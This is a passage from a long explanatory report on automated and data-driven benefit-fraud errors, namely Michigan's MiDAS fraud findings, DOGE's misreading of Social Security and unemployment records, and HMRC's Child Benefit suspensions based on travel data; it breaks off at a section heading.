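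In July 2014 another administrative judge, Nancy Bondar, attributed a false fraud notice to "the MiDAS system's inability to read fact-finding information". Her wording could fit either a conversion fault or a scanning fault. These rulings are good evidence for the individual cases, and CSG's report explains the mechanism, but again nobody has a total for such cases. One category in the agency's own list of reasons for reversals, at 7.5 percent, covers information that was on file but arrived after the decision, which is not quite the same as information the system couldn't read.

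### How many findings were wrong

The most often quoted figure, 93 percent, comes from a review that the agency finished in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind it. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them, all decided automatically by the computer, and found that 20,965 were not fraud. The rate therefore applied only to the reviewed cases, about two fifths of the total. Julia Dale, a later director of the agency, left out that limit when she wrote that the system had "a 93% error rate in making false fraud findings" (Dale 2023). She was defending her agency against a new audit and blaming the old technology.

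The full review, which ended in August 2017, produced lower reversal rates. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 unappealed findings from the same 22 months. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them. The reversal rate was 85 percent for findings the computer had decided and 44 percent for those that had gone to an investigator. If the computer had decided all 22,427 earlier cases, which is unclear from the announcement, the rate for the other computer-decided cases was about 74 percent.

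The state auditor's figure instead measures how fraud findings fared when claimants appealed to a judge. Judges affirmed 8 percent, reversed or dismissed 64 percent and sent 22 percent back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. Press reports of the February 2016 audit don't give the number of appeals or the period covered.

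| Findings counted | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings in the agency's 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% reversed |
| Computer-decided findings in the full review | 40,195 | 85% reversed |
| Findings referred to an investigator, full review | 22,589 | 44% reversed |
| Fraud findings that claimants appealed | Not in press reports | 8% affirmed |

The 8 percent does not confirm the 93 percent, even though 92 percent of appealed findings were not fully upheld. People appeal only if they know about the accusation and think they can win, and the 92 percent includes cases sent back for another look, which are not acquittals. The agency's full review covered only people who had not appealed. Judges were also hard on the agency in general, siding with it in only 21 percent of cases that did not involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer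 failed*.

A reversal also does not mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in saying this, and it gave no count. If the agency is right, the most common error in MiDAS was the rule about intent, and the lost records and averaged wages were additional problems. The 72 percent figure for averaged wages is compatible with this, because it covers only the cases with staff involvement, which produced fewer than a quarter of all reversals.

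### Why the errors lasted

Many of the accused did not know they had been accused of fraud. People who had stopped claiming had little reason to check their MiWAM account, and many had moved by the time a letter went out. Between the end of 2014 and October 2016, the post office returned to the agency several letters addressed to one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, while the state was taking her tax refunds and wages. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation only after the state had taken $11,000 from his tax refund. By his own estimate, he called the agency hundreds of times. Undark cites the state auditor's finding that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. When Russell finally got through, the agency told him he had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

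The law allowed late appeals for good cause, but the notices did not mention this. The new questionnaire also did not warn people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, although CSG had recommended such a warning and the previous form had included one.

Some claimants were partly responsible. They had agreed to keep their address current or to check their account. Patti Jo Cahoo, who faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits, admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and had not read the letters in her account. But people who no longer receive benefits can easily miss a message, and the rule treated everyone who did as a fraudster.

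Successful appeals corrected individual cases but did not change the rules for finding fraud. Judges were dismissing false findings by April 2014, 16 months before the agency switched off automatic decisions. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the rules and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, said she had not been aware of any "issues" beyond an occasional hiccup. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* reports their testimony but does not establish whether Geskey made his recommendations to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

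False fraud findings also brought in money. Penalties and interest went into a fund, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016 and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This gave the state a financial reason not to examine the findings closely. It doesn't prove that anyone kept the program running for the income, and the agency could not lower the fourfold penalty itself because state law set it.

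### What human review changed

Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The next month, the Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules carefully and found no such limit. In November, the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations.

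The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using MiDAS, but it explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that trained staff now investigated and decided every fraud case, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The agency's own review gave reason to doubt that this would be enough, because investigators had handled 22,589 of the earlier cases and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. That is about half the computer's rate, although the cases that reached investigators may have been different to begin with. Before August 2015, employees who decided cases could apply the same rules as the program, including the one about silence, and those who did would have repeated most of its errors.

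In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency still needed to gather more information before accusing anyone and to explain its reasons better. Michigan then also changed the law to prohibit fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified, and to reduce the fines.

Fraud accusations seem to have fallen sharply. MiDAS made about 27,000 fraud findings in the year to March 2015, roughly five times the usual number, and the state collected $57 million in penalties, wages and tax refunds. In a later response to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) counted 4,506 investigations in 2018 into unreported pay and similar matters, which led to $36,756 in fraud penalties. The two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

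### Lawsuits and defences

Several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal non-profit, sued agency officials in federal court in 2015. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed in the settlement to send fraud notices by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could assign to particular weeks, and hold off collecting while an appeal was pending. It stressed that it had already adopted these practices. Wanda Stokes, who oversaw the agency, apologised in January 2017, and by August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In March 2020, however, the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had accused.

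Cahoo, Cole, Mendyk, Pak and a fifth claimant brought a separate federal case that also named the contractors. FAST Enterprises, the software company that built MiDAS, argued that it had only coded the rules the agency supplied, and an agency manager agreed that the agency alone controlled them. CSG argued that it had no power to set policy. It had advised that an examiner should review each decision the system recommended, but it had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" and to cut the number of innocent answers on the questionnaire. Both companies argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. They also called automatic adjudication a "myth" and said MiDAS used no artificial intelligence. The judge answered that the claimants had never said it did. They had complained that both employees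 and software applied rules that required a fraud finding when no reply came, and he let the claims against both companies go ahead.

In June 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to the supervisors, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (available on FindLaw). By then the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four claimants remained. The agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money, and the court knew of no earlier ruling that clearly made this unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at the time.

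In a state class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages from the state. That October, the attorney general announced a $20 million settlement.

### The replacement of MiDAS

The agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a successor to MiDAS for $78 million. In December 2023 it expected the new system to be fully working in 2025, but the launch slipped to 9 November 2026. According to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026), the new system, MiUI, completely replaces the old one, and state officials want it to handle routine claims so that staff can spend more time on complicated ones.

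To make the switch, the agency shut its offices, telephone lines and website for a week. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, reported that staff would use the time to transfer historical and current claimant records into MiUI. The agency had also moved claimant records to a new system in 2013, but that transfer carried over suspicions of fraud without the supporting documents.

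## Impossible ages in American benefit records

In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) twice announced that the government had paid benefits to people of impossible ages. DOGE was a cost-cutting team that President Trump created that January under the businessman Elon Musk. In February Musk claimed that people aged 150 were on the Social Security rolls. In April DOGE reported unemployment benefits for infants, people over 115 and people not yet born. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules to millions of records, but in this case human analysts searched the records and their superiors announced the results. No language model is known to have played a part. Few people disputed the counts, but DOGE misinterpreted the records.

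### How the February claim arose

The suspicion of fraud began with a different database. In early February, a DOGE team at the Treasury, which sends out payments for other federal agencies, saw money going to people who seemed to be dead or to have no Social Security number. *Inside DOGE's Chaotic Takeover of Social Security* (Berzon, Nehamas and Bernard) reports that the team had not understood the data. Dozens of employees at the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, reviewed the supposed discrepancies. "These payments are valid," an acting deputy commissioner wrote about one group of them. The agency's new chief information officer, who described himself as a member of DOGE, replied that DOGE would not trust career civil servants. He wanted Akash Bobba, a 21-year-old DOGE programmer, to do his own analysis.

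On 11 February Musk told reporters in the Oval Office that "we've got people in there that are 150 years old". *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?* (Jacobson, 2025) quotes his guess that they were probably dead. Five days later Musk posted a table that he said showed the number of people in each age group "with the death field set to FALSE", and joked that vampires might be collecting Social Security (Fox News, *Elon Musk says millions in Social Security database*). The table listed more than 20 million people aged 100 or older.

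Bobba had made the table. He had sorted everyone with a Social Security number by age and found more than 12 million people over 120, according to Hager's *The Untold Saga Of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025). SSA officials told Hager and Berzon's team that Bobba knew Musk was misinterpreting the figures and had tried to tell him. On 4 March Trump nevertheless told Congress that there were 3.5 million people aged 140 to 149 and that "money is being paid to many of them".

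### The register of number holders

The figures seem to have come from a file called the Numident, according to a New York Times analysis that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald republished. The Numident has an entry for each person with a Social Security number, and the entry stays there after the person dies. Americans need a number to work and pay tax, so the file includes many people who never claimed a benefit. By March 2023 SSA had issued about 531 million numbers. Only about 68 million people receive Social Security benefits, and SSA records their payments in separate files.

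PolitiFact added up all the age groups in Musk's own table and got about 398 million people. That is more than the population of the United States, so the table could not have counted only pensioners, or even only living residents.

Musk's phrase "set to FALSE" was also misleading, because it sounds like a finding that the person is alive, which an empty death date doesn't establish. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) says that the people in question "do not have a date of death associated with their record" and might not be receiving benefits. The agency mentions only missing dates, so the FALSE may have come from the query and not from the file. Musk's team had asked for everyone without a date of death, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *150 Year Olds Aren't Getting Social Security* (2025).

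### Why millions of death dates are missing

SSA collects death reports to run its own programs, and its officials say they do not try to account for every death in the country. The agency needs a pensioner's date of death to stop payments, but it has much less need for the date of death of someone who never claimed benefits.

*Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), an audit by SSA's independent Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of the gap. The auditors counted 18.9 million people in the Numident who were born in 1920 or earlier and had no death date. Of these, 10.9 million were born before 1900. The auditors thought that most had died decades ago, before electronic death reporting, and that SSA had either not received or not recorded reports of their deaths.

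In about 2.5 million cases SSA did have the death in its own records, but not in the right place:

- About 1.7 million people had more than one number, and staff entered the death under only one of them. SSA recorded the death of a man born in 1901 in this way in 1988, and his other entry still has no death date.
- For about 623,000 people, SSA stopped the payments and entered the death in its payment records but did not copy it to the Numident. One was a woman born in 1917 who died in April 2005.
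- About 144,000 were workers whose deaths appear in records of payments to their families. A man born in 1895 died in 1956, and SSA paid his widow a survivor's benefit until 1973. The payment record has his date of death, but the Numident does not.

SSA had created about 6.2 million of the entries to process benefit claims from before March 1972, including claims for death benefits. SSA therefore gave some people a Social Security number because they had died, but their entries still had no death date decades later.

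The auditors inferred from missing records that most of the others were dead. About 7 million of the 18.9 million had no recorded earnings, and another 7.6 million last had earnings between 1937 and 1950. Some 13.3 million, if alive, would have been older than the oldest known person. A person born in 1890 who has not worked or drawn a pension for 50 years is almost certainly dead, so missing records are much better evidence here than they were in Robodebt and Michigan, where they were a poor basis for debts and fraud findings.

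SSA analyst Michelle Kowalski had to take DOGE team member Cole Killian through the records of extremely old people. According to Hager, she told him repeatedly that many of them were born before states reported births and deaths to the federal government. In the agency's early days, some people did not know their own birthdays.

The auditors themselves had misread the same file in 2015, when they counted 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no death date. The 2023 team found that this count was incomplete because the earlier data had inadvertently included only entries with either of two codes, both for claims filed before March 1972.

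### How many of them SSA was paying

About 44,000 of the 18.9 million, or roughly one in 430, were receiving payments at the time of the 2023 audit. Those payments were not necessarily wrong, since a living centenarian should have no death date. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the United States in 2021, so all 44,000 could have been alive, though the audit does not establish how many were.

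Hardly anyone at the ages Musk and Trump talked about was receiving benefits. SSA has automatically stopped payments to people older than 115 since September 2015, according to CBS News' *New Social Security chief refutes claims of deceased people over 100*. Berzon and colleagues mention rare exceptions, and also cite a 2015 audit that found 13 people older than 112 still receiving benefits.

The misreading would not have survived one query, which looks up the people in the register in the payment records. With invented table names, it might read:

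```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT n.ssn)
FROM number_holders AS n
JOIN current_payments AS p ON p.ssn = n.ssn
WHERE n.birth_year <= 1920
  AND n.death_date IS NULL
```

The JOIN line keeps only people who appear in both tables. It reduces the answer from 18.9 million to about 44,000, based on the inspector general's figures. The result had been public since July 2023.

SSA does sometimes pay dead people. In 2021 the inspector general found that, from 1998 to 2019, SSA had paid $298 million to about 24,000 people after their deaths. PolitiFact reports that the government recovered about $84 million of it. Most of these people had died fairly recently, so a search for 150-year-olds would have missed them.

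Missing death dates also help criminals, though mostly outside the pension system. SSA uses the Numident to compile the Death Master File, a list of dead people that banks and other agencies use to check identities. A dead person with no death date in the Numident does not appear on the list. The inspector general began the 2015 audit after learning that a man had opened several bank accounts with the Social Security numbers of people born in the 1800s. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and self-employed people reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 different wage reports. A good deal of this may well be fraud, but the $8.5 billion is earnings reported to SSA, not benefits it paid.

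The inspector general therefore wanted SSA to fill the gaps, and SSA refused. In 2015 the agency had estimated that marking very old people as presumed dead would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million. It argued that the work would bring little benefit to its own programs, would probably need a new regulation and might mark living people as dead. The inspector general replied that the risk was small for people born in the 1800s who had not worked or received a payment in more than 50 years. That seems right, but SSA's caution was more reasonable for people born around 1920, some of whom were still alive.

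### The COBOL explanation

Many of Musk's critics had a different explanation, which became popular before he published the table. SSA's old software uses COBOL, a programming language more than 60 years old. They said that COBOL has no special type for dates, so it stores a date as a number counted from 20 May 1875, the day of an international convention on the metre. By their account, a missing birth date is stored as zero, which means 1875, so everybody without a recorded birth date would appear to be 150 in 2025.

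WIRED helped to spread the idea but presented it as only one possibility, and FlowingData (2025) quotes its version. Jacobson, writing for PolitiFact, reported that experts who had worked closely with SSA found it plausible. CBS News stated it as fact. Daily Kos' *Nope There are no 150 year olds on Social Security* made the boldest and most easily tested version of the claim, that all the 150-year-olds had the same birthday.

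The argument relies on ISO 8601, an international standard for dates, but iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch* shows that the standard gives it little support. ISO 8601 sets out how to write a date as text, for example 1875-05-20. It does not count days from a starting point, so it has no zero that could turn into 1875. The 2004 edition did mention 20 May 1875, but only as a reference day for defining the calendar, and the 2019 edition dropped it. SSA created its main payment record in 1962, 26 years before the first edition of ISO 8601 came out in 1988. When readers questioned the story, Daily Kos added that early versions of COBOL had followed the 2004 edition, which came out about four decades after those versions.

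The argument is partly correct. COBOL has no date type, as Chaney's *COBOL, Dates, May 20, 1875, and Disinformation* confirms, but it has no default date either. Programmers have to decide how to store a missing date. SSA therefore has its own convention for recording a missing birth date, and nobody can infer that convention from the programming language.

SSA's published data provide a better test. In 2007 the agency released earnings records for a sample of 1 percent of all Social Security numbers, after removing 5,935 people with a birth year before 1870 and 4 with a missing birth year. Its files could evidently hold birth years before 1875 and mark others as missing. A plot of the sample's birth years in the iter.ca article shows no spike in 1875.

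Musk's table contradicts the explanation too. A single default date would give everyone with a missing birthday the same age. A person born on 20 May 1875 was still 149 when Musk posted the table, and so belonged in the group aged 140 to 149. (A program that simply subtracted 1875 from 2025 would have put them in the next group.) In either case one group should be much larger than its neighbours. These are the groups around it:

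| Age in Musk's table | People with no recorded death |
|---|---|
| 120–129 | 3.5 million |
| 130–139 | 3.9 million |
| 140–149 | 3.5 million |
| 150–159 | 1.3 million |

The largest group is aged 130 to 139, too young for a default birth date of 1875 to explain. The inspector general's counts are just as spread out. About 8 million of the 18.9 million people were born between 1900 and 1920, also too late for the default date to explain.

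The table has only ten-year age groups, so it can't rule out that some thousands of people in one group share a placeholder birthday. The 1 percent sample shows single years, but it is older and much smaller. Some of the birth dates are certainly wrong, because one person in the table is over 360. But there is almost no evidence that the COBOL story explains the millions of very old people. The story is about missing birth dates, while the people in the table had birth dates, most of them probably correct, and lacked a date of death.

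A default date was a reasonable guess when Musk had mentioned only the age of 150, but not after 16 February, when anyone could look at the table. The critics were right that SSA was not paying these people, but like Musk, they had assigned a meaning to a column in a database they did not know. Several news organisations repeated their explanation without checking it, although the real reason had been in the inspector general's reports since 2015.

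### Corrections since 2025

DOGE's leaders told SSA staff to mark people older than 120 as dead. Fortune (2025) reported that at least seven DOGE staff members had read-only access to the Numident by mid-March. In May DOGE announced that SSA had finished after 11 weeks and had marked about 12.3 million people as dead. NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* (2025) adds that some difficult cases remained, such as people with two or more birth dates on file.

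The auditors had been asking for a clean-up like this for a decade, and it may help the banks and agencies that rely on the Death Master File. It did not save the pension system money. A DOGE memo that Berzon and colleagues saw predicted that the clean-up "will have no impact on benefits". Frank Bisignano, who took over as head of SSA in May 2025, said that DOGE's work was "100 percent accurate". That may be true of Bobba's table, but not of what Musk and Trump said about it.

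In October 2026 SSA announced a larger correction. Fox Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026) reports that the agency called it the largest in its history and part of its fight against fraud. The total of nearly 50 million is more than twice the number of entries in the 2023 audit, so it presumably includes other kinds of error.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General has also looked at the opposite mistake, listing a living person as dead, which does far more harm to the person concerned. That person can lose a bank account, be unable to get credit and have trouble finding work. According to the office, 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths that SSA reported adding to the Numident in a period ending in 2025 were wrong, or 0.22 percent. In July 2026 the office published *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always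 Document Reasons*, about how staff remove such entries.

Officials also allegedly considered making this mistake on purpose. CPA Practice Advisor's *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* describes a disclosure by Jeremiah Schofield, a former SSA executive, which two Democratic senators made public in June 2026. Schofield alleges that a former DOGE official proposed giving death dates to about 2.7 million living people to disrupt their lives and push them to leave the country.

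### Unemployment benefits for infants and the unborn

DOGE's second claim concerned unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal law. In April 2025 it announced the results of "an initial survey" of claims since 2020. Sedensky (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is claiming victory after uncovering $382 million*, gives the figures:

| Recorded age of claimant | People | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
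| Over 115 | 24,500 | $59 million |
| Between 1 and 5 | 28,000 | $254 million |
| Birth date more than 15 years in the future | 9,700 | $69 million |
| Total | 62,200 | $382 million |

According to DOGE's post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Labor Department touts DOGE’s ‘incredible discovery’*, one claimant with a birthday in 2154 had received $41,000. The labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, repeated the findings to Trump at a Cabinet meeting, where people laughed at the claims by unborn children.

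The records had passed to the federal government from the states, where staff knew the reasons for odd entries. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say* (2025) explains that the states had given the records, which covered an estimated 46 million workers, to the Labor Department's inspector general, partly as a condition of grants to modernise their systems. After an executive order in March 2025, Chavez-DeRemer told the inspector general to give the department "unfettered access" to them.

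### Pseudo claims

During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits on a very large scale. A state has to keep a record of each fraudulent claim because it paid out money that it may want to recover. But the record has the victim's name and Social Security number on it, so if the victim later loses a job and applies for benefits, the state's automatic checks may find the earlier claim and block the new one.

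The Labor Department's solution was to move details of the fraud to a separate record, known as a pseudo claim. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the guidance also required states to make sure that victims did not have to repay the stolen money or receive a tax form for it. Some states gave the pseudo claims impossible birth dates to make them easy to recognise.

For example, a thief collects $9,000 in the name of a nurse born in 1985. When the state discovers the theft, it moves the claim to a pseudo record with a birth year of 1900. This clears the nurse's own record, so the nurse has no difficulty claiming benefits after being laid off the following year. An analyst who later searches for very old claimants will find the fraudulent $9,000 payment listed under a person of about 125 who does not exist.

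The birth year in this example is a sentinel value. Officials chose these dates because they were conspicuously strange, but DOGE took the strangeness as evidence that nobody had been checking the records.

Accounts differ on when the guidance came out. Sedensky dates the memo to about two weeks after Trump signed the pandemic relief law on 27 March 2020. But the U.S. Department of Labor's *Response to Draft Alert Memorandum* (2023) cites a letter to the states from 13 April 2021, just over a year after the law. The department's official page for that letter, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 16-21*, lists its "program year" as 2020, so the earlier date may come from a misreading of that field.

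### The auditors' earlier mistake

The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General had found these records a year and a half before DOGE did. Its September 2023 report, *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight*, identified $66.5 million in potentially fraudulent payments to people aged 100 or older and $1.2 billion to children under 14, from March 2020 to April 2022. The auditors were more careful than DOGE and acknowledged that the claims could be legitimate.

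A comparison of the states also showed large differences. Michigan seemed to have paid unemployment benefits to more than 58 percent of its residents aged 100 or older. The figures for Rhode Island, California and Georgia were between 18 and 23 percent, and the average for the other 46 states was 1.2 percent. Michigan's unemployment agency, which had used MiDAS, probably kept its records differently. It is hard to believe that people over 100 were nearly 50 times as likely to be out of work there as in most other states.

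The part of the Labor Department that oversees unemployment insurance saw the auditors' draft and had its regional office ask the state about the records. The state replied that about 90 percent of them were pseudo claims, and that it had deliberately used much older birth dates for those claims. The department passed this on to the auditors and warned that the 58 percent figure could lead to "sensationalism", but the auditors published it.

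The reply explains most of the anomaly but perhaps not all. If each record represented one person, removing 90 percent of them would lower Michigan's figure to about 6 percent, still five times the average elsewhere. Some of the remaining claims may have been undetected fraud.

DOGE could have discovered its misreading by asking the states whether they had already classified these claims as fraud. The inspector general had already published a count by state, which DOGE could have used to decide which states to ask first.

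### What was true in the April claim

States had actually made the payments behind DOGE's second table, whereas most of the 150-year-olds had received nothing, and thieves had taken much of the money. Michele Evermore, who had worked on unemployment insurance at the Labor Department under President Biden, wrote in *Evermore Statement on Doge Tweets* (2025) that the odd dates were probably traces of known fraud by criminals who had used data from past breaches, such as the one at the credit bureau Equifax. John Pallasch, who ran the department's employment and training branch in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg Law that DOGE had ignored the expertise of career staff and the more important matter of whether states were getting the stolen money back.

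DOGE wrongly presented the fraud as a discovery and made the problem look much smaller than it was. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. DOGE's $382 million is less than half a percent of that.

The evidence that states had already caught these thefts is uneven. For the oldest claimants, it comes from the state's 2023 reply. For birth dates in the future, it comes from former officials, who told Bloomberg Law that states used them as markers. The evidence is weakest for the children aged 1 to 5, whose claims account for two thirds of the money. Sedensky writes that pseudo claims produced records of toddlers as well as centenarians, but the department's 2023 memo discusses only claimants over 100. Some of the records may belong to real children whose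 numbers a thief had used, in fraud the state had never noticed. When Sedensky's article appeared, DOGE had not explained how it found the claims or whether they overlapped with those investigators already knew about.

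## British child benefit: a missing return flight read as emigration

In the autumn of 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit for nearly 24,000 claimants because it had a record of them leaving the country but none of them returning. By July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the payments, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). HMRC's records lacked return journeys, much as the American Social Security register lacked dates of death. The claimants were selected using fixed criteria and HMRC staff decided to stop each payment, so this case did not involve a language model either.

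About 6.9 million families get Child Benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. With some exceptions, claimants have to live in the United Kingdom. But after approving a claim for a newborn, HMRC might not contact the parent again until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of HMRC's response in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC originally estimated that it lost between £10 million and £30 million a year to people who had left.

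### What the travel data recorded

HMRC turned to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. Airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators have to send the Home Office their passengers' details before each journey. These records show who intended to travel, so they still include people who miss their flight. Britain does not collect border-control data on people who leave. It does collect data on people who enter, but that data is not held on the systems the Home Office uses to share records. In effect, a "departure" or "return" was only a planned journey.

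HMRC at first used only the airline records, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train appeared to still be abroad. The land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland was a larger gap, because it has no passport checks. The Detail, a Belfast news site that helped expose the problem, describes one case in *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. A mother flew from Belfast to Italy in May 2025 and came home through Dublin, less than two hours from Belfast by bus. HMRC wrote to her that "we have no record of your return".

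Other people had never left. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* mentions a woman who was in intensive care with sepsis when she supposedly emigrated, and a family who turned back at the departure gate because a child had a seizure. Tina Pearson, who has no passport, learned that she had supposedly moved to Spain. Her case looks like a mix-up with somebody else's record. None of the known gaps explains the case of Simon Pilbrow, who flew out of Heathrow for a five-day holiday in 2023 and returned to the same airport.

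A missing return record is evidence of emigration only if a return would have been recorded. Airlines almost always report passengers who fly home to Heathrow, so a gap in the data for a family who would return that way is a reason to ask questions. A family who would return to Belfast through Dublin will have no return record whether or not they came home, so the gap is no evidence that they emigrated. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where somebody lived and could only be a starting point for enquiries.

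### The 2024 pilot

The law that allowed the two departments to share data required a pilot, which HMRC ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office checked them against 12 months of airline data and returned 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these, for example because the claimant had died or was already under investigation.

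Experienced staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They found 527 people who still had a job in Britain and left them alone. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and stopped their payments immediately. As under Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on the claimants, who were asked to show that they lived in the country.

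HMRC found 2,245 of these people ineligible. That is 61 percent of the enquiries and 54 percent of the 4,183 matches. The percentages differ because the payroll check removed about 12 percent of the matches before the enquiries began.

HMRC's other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in about half of cases, so 61 percent looked good, and HMRC took it as support for stopping payments immediately. But it also meant HMRC had stopped paying 1,411 families who were entitled to the benefit. These families and the 527 people cleared by the payroll check made up about 1 percent of the 200,000 claimants in the sample, so a small error rate in a large group had again produced nearly half of the apparent findings.

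The early results had looked even better, with only 933 of the 3,656 found eligible, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The later count is 478 higher, so many people whom HMRC had first judged to be abroad turned out to be entitled.

### What HMRC changed for the rollout

HMRC had planned to staff the full programme with people from its tax credits work, who were used to investigating claims, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes some judgment. For example, a pension from a former employer can look like wages, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living abroad. HMRC thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, long after the payments had stopped.

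Operations and policy staff made that decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was in charge of the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The cross-government board that approved the rollout that summer did not hear about the change. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Marks gave MPs a slightly different reason for the decision in January 2026, saying that the aim was to streamline the process and that staff had thought the timing of the check would make no material difference.

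The second change was unintended. The Home Office's matching covered five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. It had not noticed earlier because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer period explains how Pilbrow could lose his benefit in 2025 because of a holiday in 2023. It also made HMRC more likely to question claims for children who had not yet been born at the time of the supposed emigration.

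HMRC also sent a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, to anyone whose recorded trip was to a country in the European Economic Area. HMRC believes this was most of the people it contacted. Some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. It did not test the form. Parents had to find bank statements, school letters and medical records while their payments were suspended.

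HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the programme's first seven weeks and about 22,000 in the next seven. Calls from claimants rose sharply in October, and at the end of that month HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. By then it had closed only about 3,000.

### What the payroll check could and could not do

HMRC then trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler version of the payroll check on everyone whose payments it had stopped. By the middle of November this had restored 5,327 payments. The National Audit Office compares the results with the pilot's:

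| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, then, 59 percent of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible or had a job in Britain.

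Payroll records are useful here because employers produce them independently of border data. If a cancelled trip is wrongly recorded as a departure, an employee's monthly wages will still appear in payroll. More border data would have been less useful, because adding ferry passengers would supply some of the missing returns but would not correct the records of people who never boarded their outbound flight.

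Regular British wages are good evidence that someone is in the country, but a lack of wages is little evidence that they have left, because self-employed people and parents without a job have none. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that people who are self-employed or on benefits make up most of the cases.

Most public criticism focused on the missing payroll check, but its absence explains less than half of the harm. If HMRC had applied the simplified check first, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries instead of 23,794. About 49 percent of those people would have been ineligible, and HMRC would still have stopped the payments of 8,829 families who were entitled to them. To spare those families too, HMRC would have had to ask them before stopping their payments, which it had not done in the pilot either.

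### How firm the outcomes are

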